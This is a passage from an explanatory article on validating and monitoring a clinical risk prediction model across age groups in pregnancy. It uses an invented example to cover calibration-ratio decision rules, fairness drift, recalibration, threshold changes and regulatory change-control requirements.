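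The developers would have to set the rule for these decisions before seeing the results. Here "use" requires the whole interval for the ratio to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. For teenagers the interval is entirely below 1, so the model probably overstates their risk, and the warning should include this. For women in their forties, the model could be right, or the true risk could be about 50% higher than predicted. "Collect more data" is the right response for researchers, but doctors also need to know what to do today, so the row contains a second decision. A hospital with a good alternative way to assess these women might reasonably choose "do not use" instead.

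This rule judges each band against a fixed standard and does not require equal results. Matos and colleagues prefer setting a minimum acceptable performance for all groups to requiring exact equality. They note that a gap between AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 can have very different clinical consequences from a gap between 0.70 and 0.60. The margin of 0.8 to 1.25 is an example, and a complication whose treatment is dangerous might need a narrower one.

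### Keeping the table up to date

A model that works for an age group when a hospital adopts it may later stop working for that group, because treatments and patients change. Matos and colleagues warn of "fairness drift", in which the groups that initially benefited least may also be the first to see performance decline. Alderman and colleagues recommend repeated evaluation for this reason.

Each year of use would add data to the table's validation columns. Suppose the imaginary model's hospitals have 20,000 pregnancies a year, with the same mix of ages and the same results as in the first validation. After three more years, the table would include 208 events among women in their forties. The ratio would still be 1.18, but its interval would have narrowed to 1.04 to 1.34. The hospitals would then have good evidence that the model understates these women's risk, and the developers should recalibrate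 it for this age group.

Combining several years of data makes the estimate more precise but can hide a recent change, so the table should also give the latest year separately. The single-year figure is much more useful for the larger groups. With 430 events a year, the ratio for women in their twenties is known to within about 10%, but with 52 events, the ratio for women in their forties is known only to within about 30%, and a substantial decline could easily go unnoticed in one year's data. Hospitals could combine their results to detect such a decline sooner.

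The hospitals also need to record who received treatment, because effective treatment makes a model appear to overstate risk, as in the earlier aspirin example. This could hide the error for women in their forties, whose risks are most often above the threshold.

Monitoring alone doesn't change the model, so the interval widths and effective sample sizes stay the same. Rebuilding the model with one year's 20,000 pregnancies added to the original 40,000 would narrow the typical interval for women in their forties from 5.3 to about 4.3 points. If the developers only recalibrate the model for one age band, the correction is itself an estimate, based here on as few as 52 events, so the new intervals should include its uncertainty.

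The share of women whose interval crosses the threshold can change when a clinic moves its threshold, as the Romanian clinic did for aspirin. If the threshold in the invented example fell from 8% to 5%, the share would rise from 5% to about 17% for women in their twenties and fall from 53% to about 35% for women in their forties. Anyone who changes the threshold should recalculate this column and review the decisions.

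Updating a model that is a medical device can require the regulator's approval. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how manufacturers can get planned changes authorised in advance. For example, a manufacturer could specify that it will recalibrate the model for an age band once the interval for that band's observed-to-expected ratio excludes 1, and describe how it will test the new version. Once the postponed duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 72 of the EU AI Act will require providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life.
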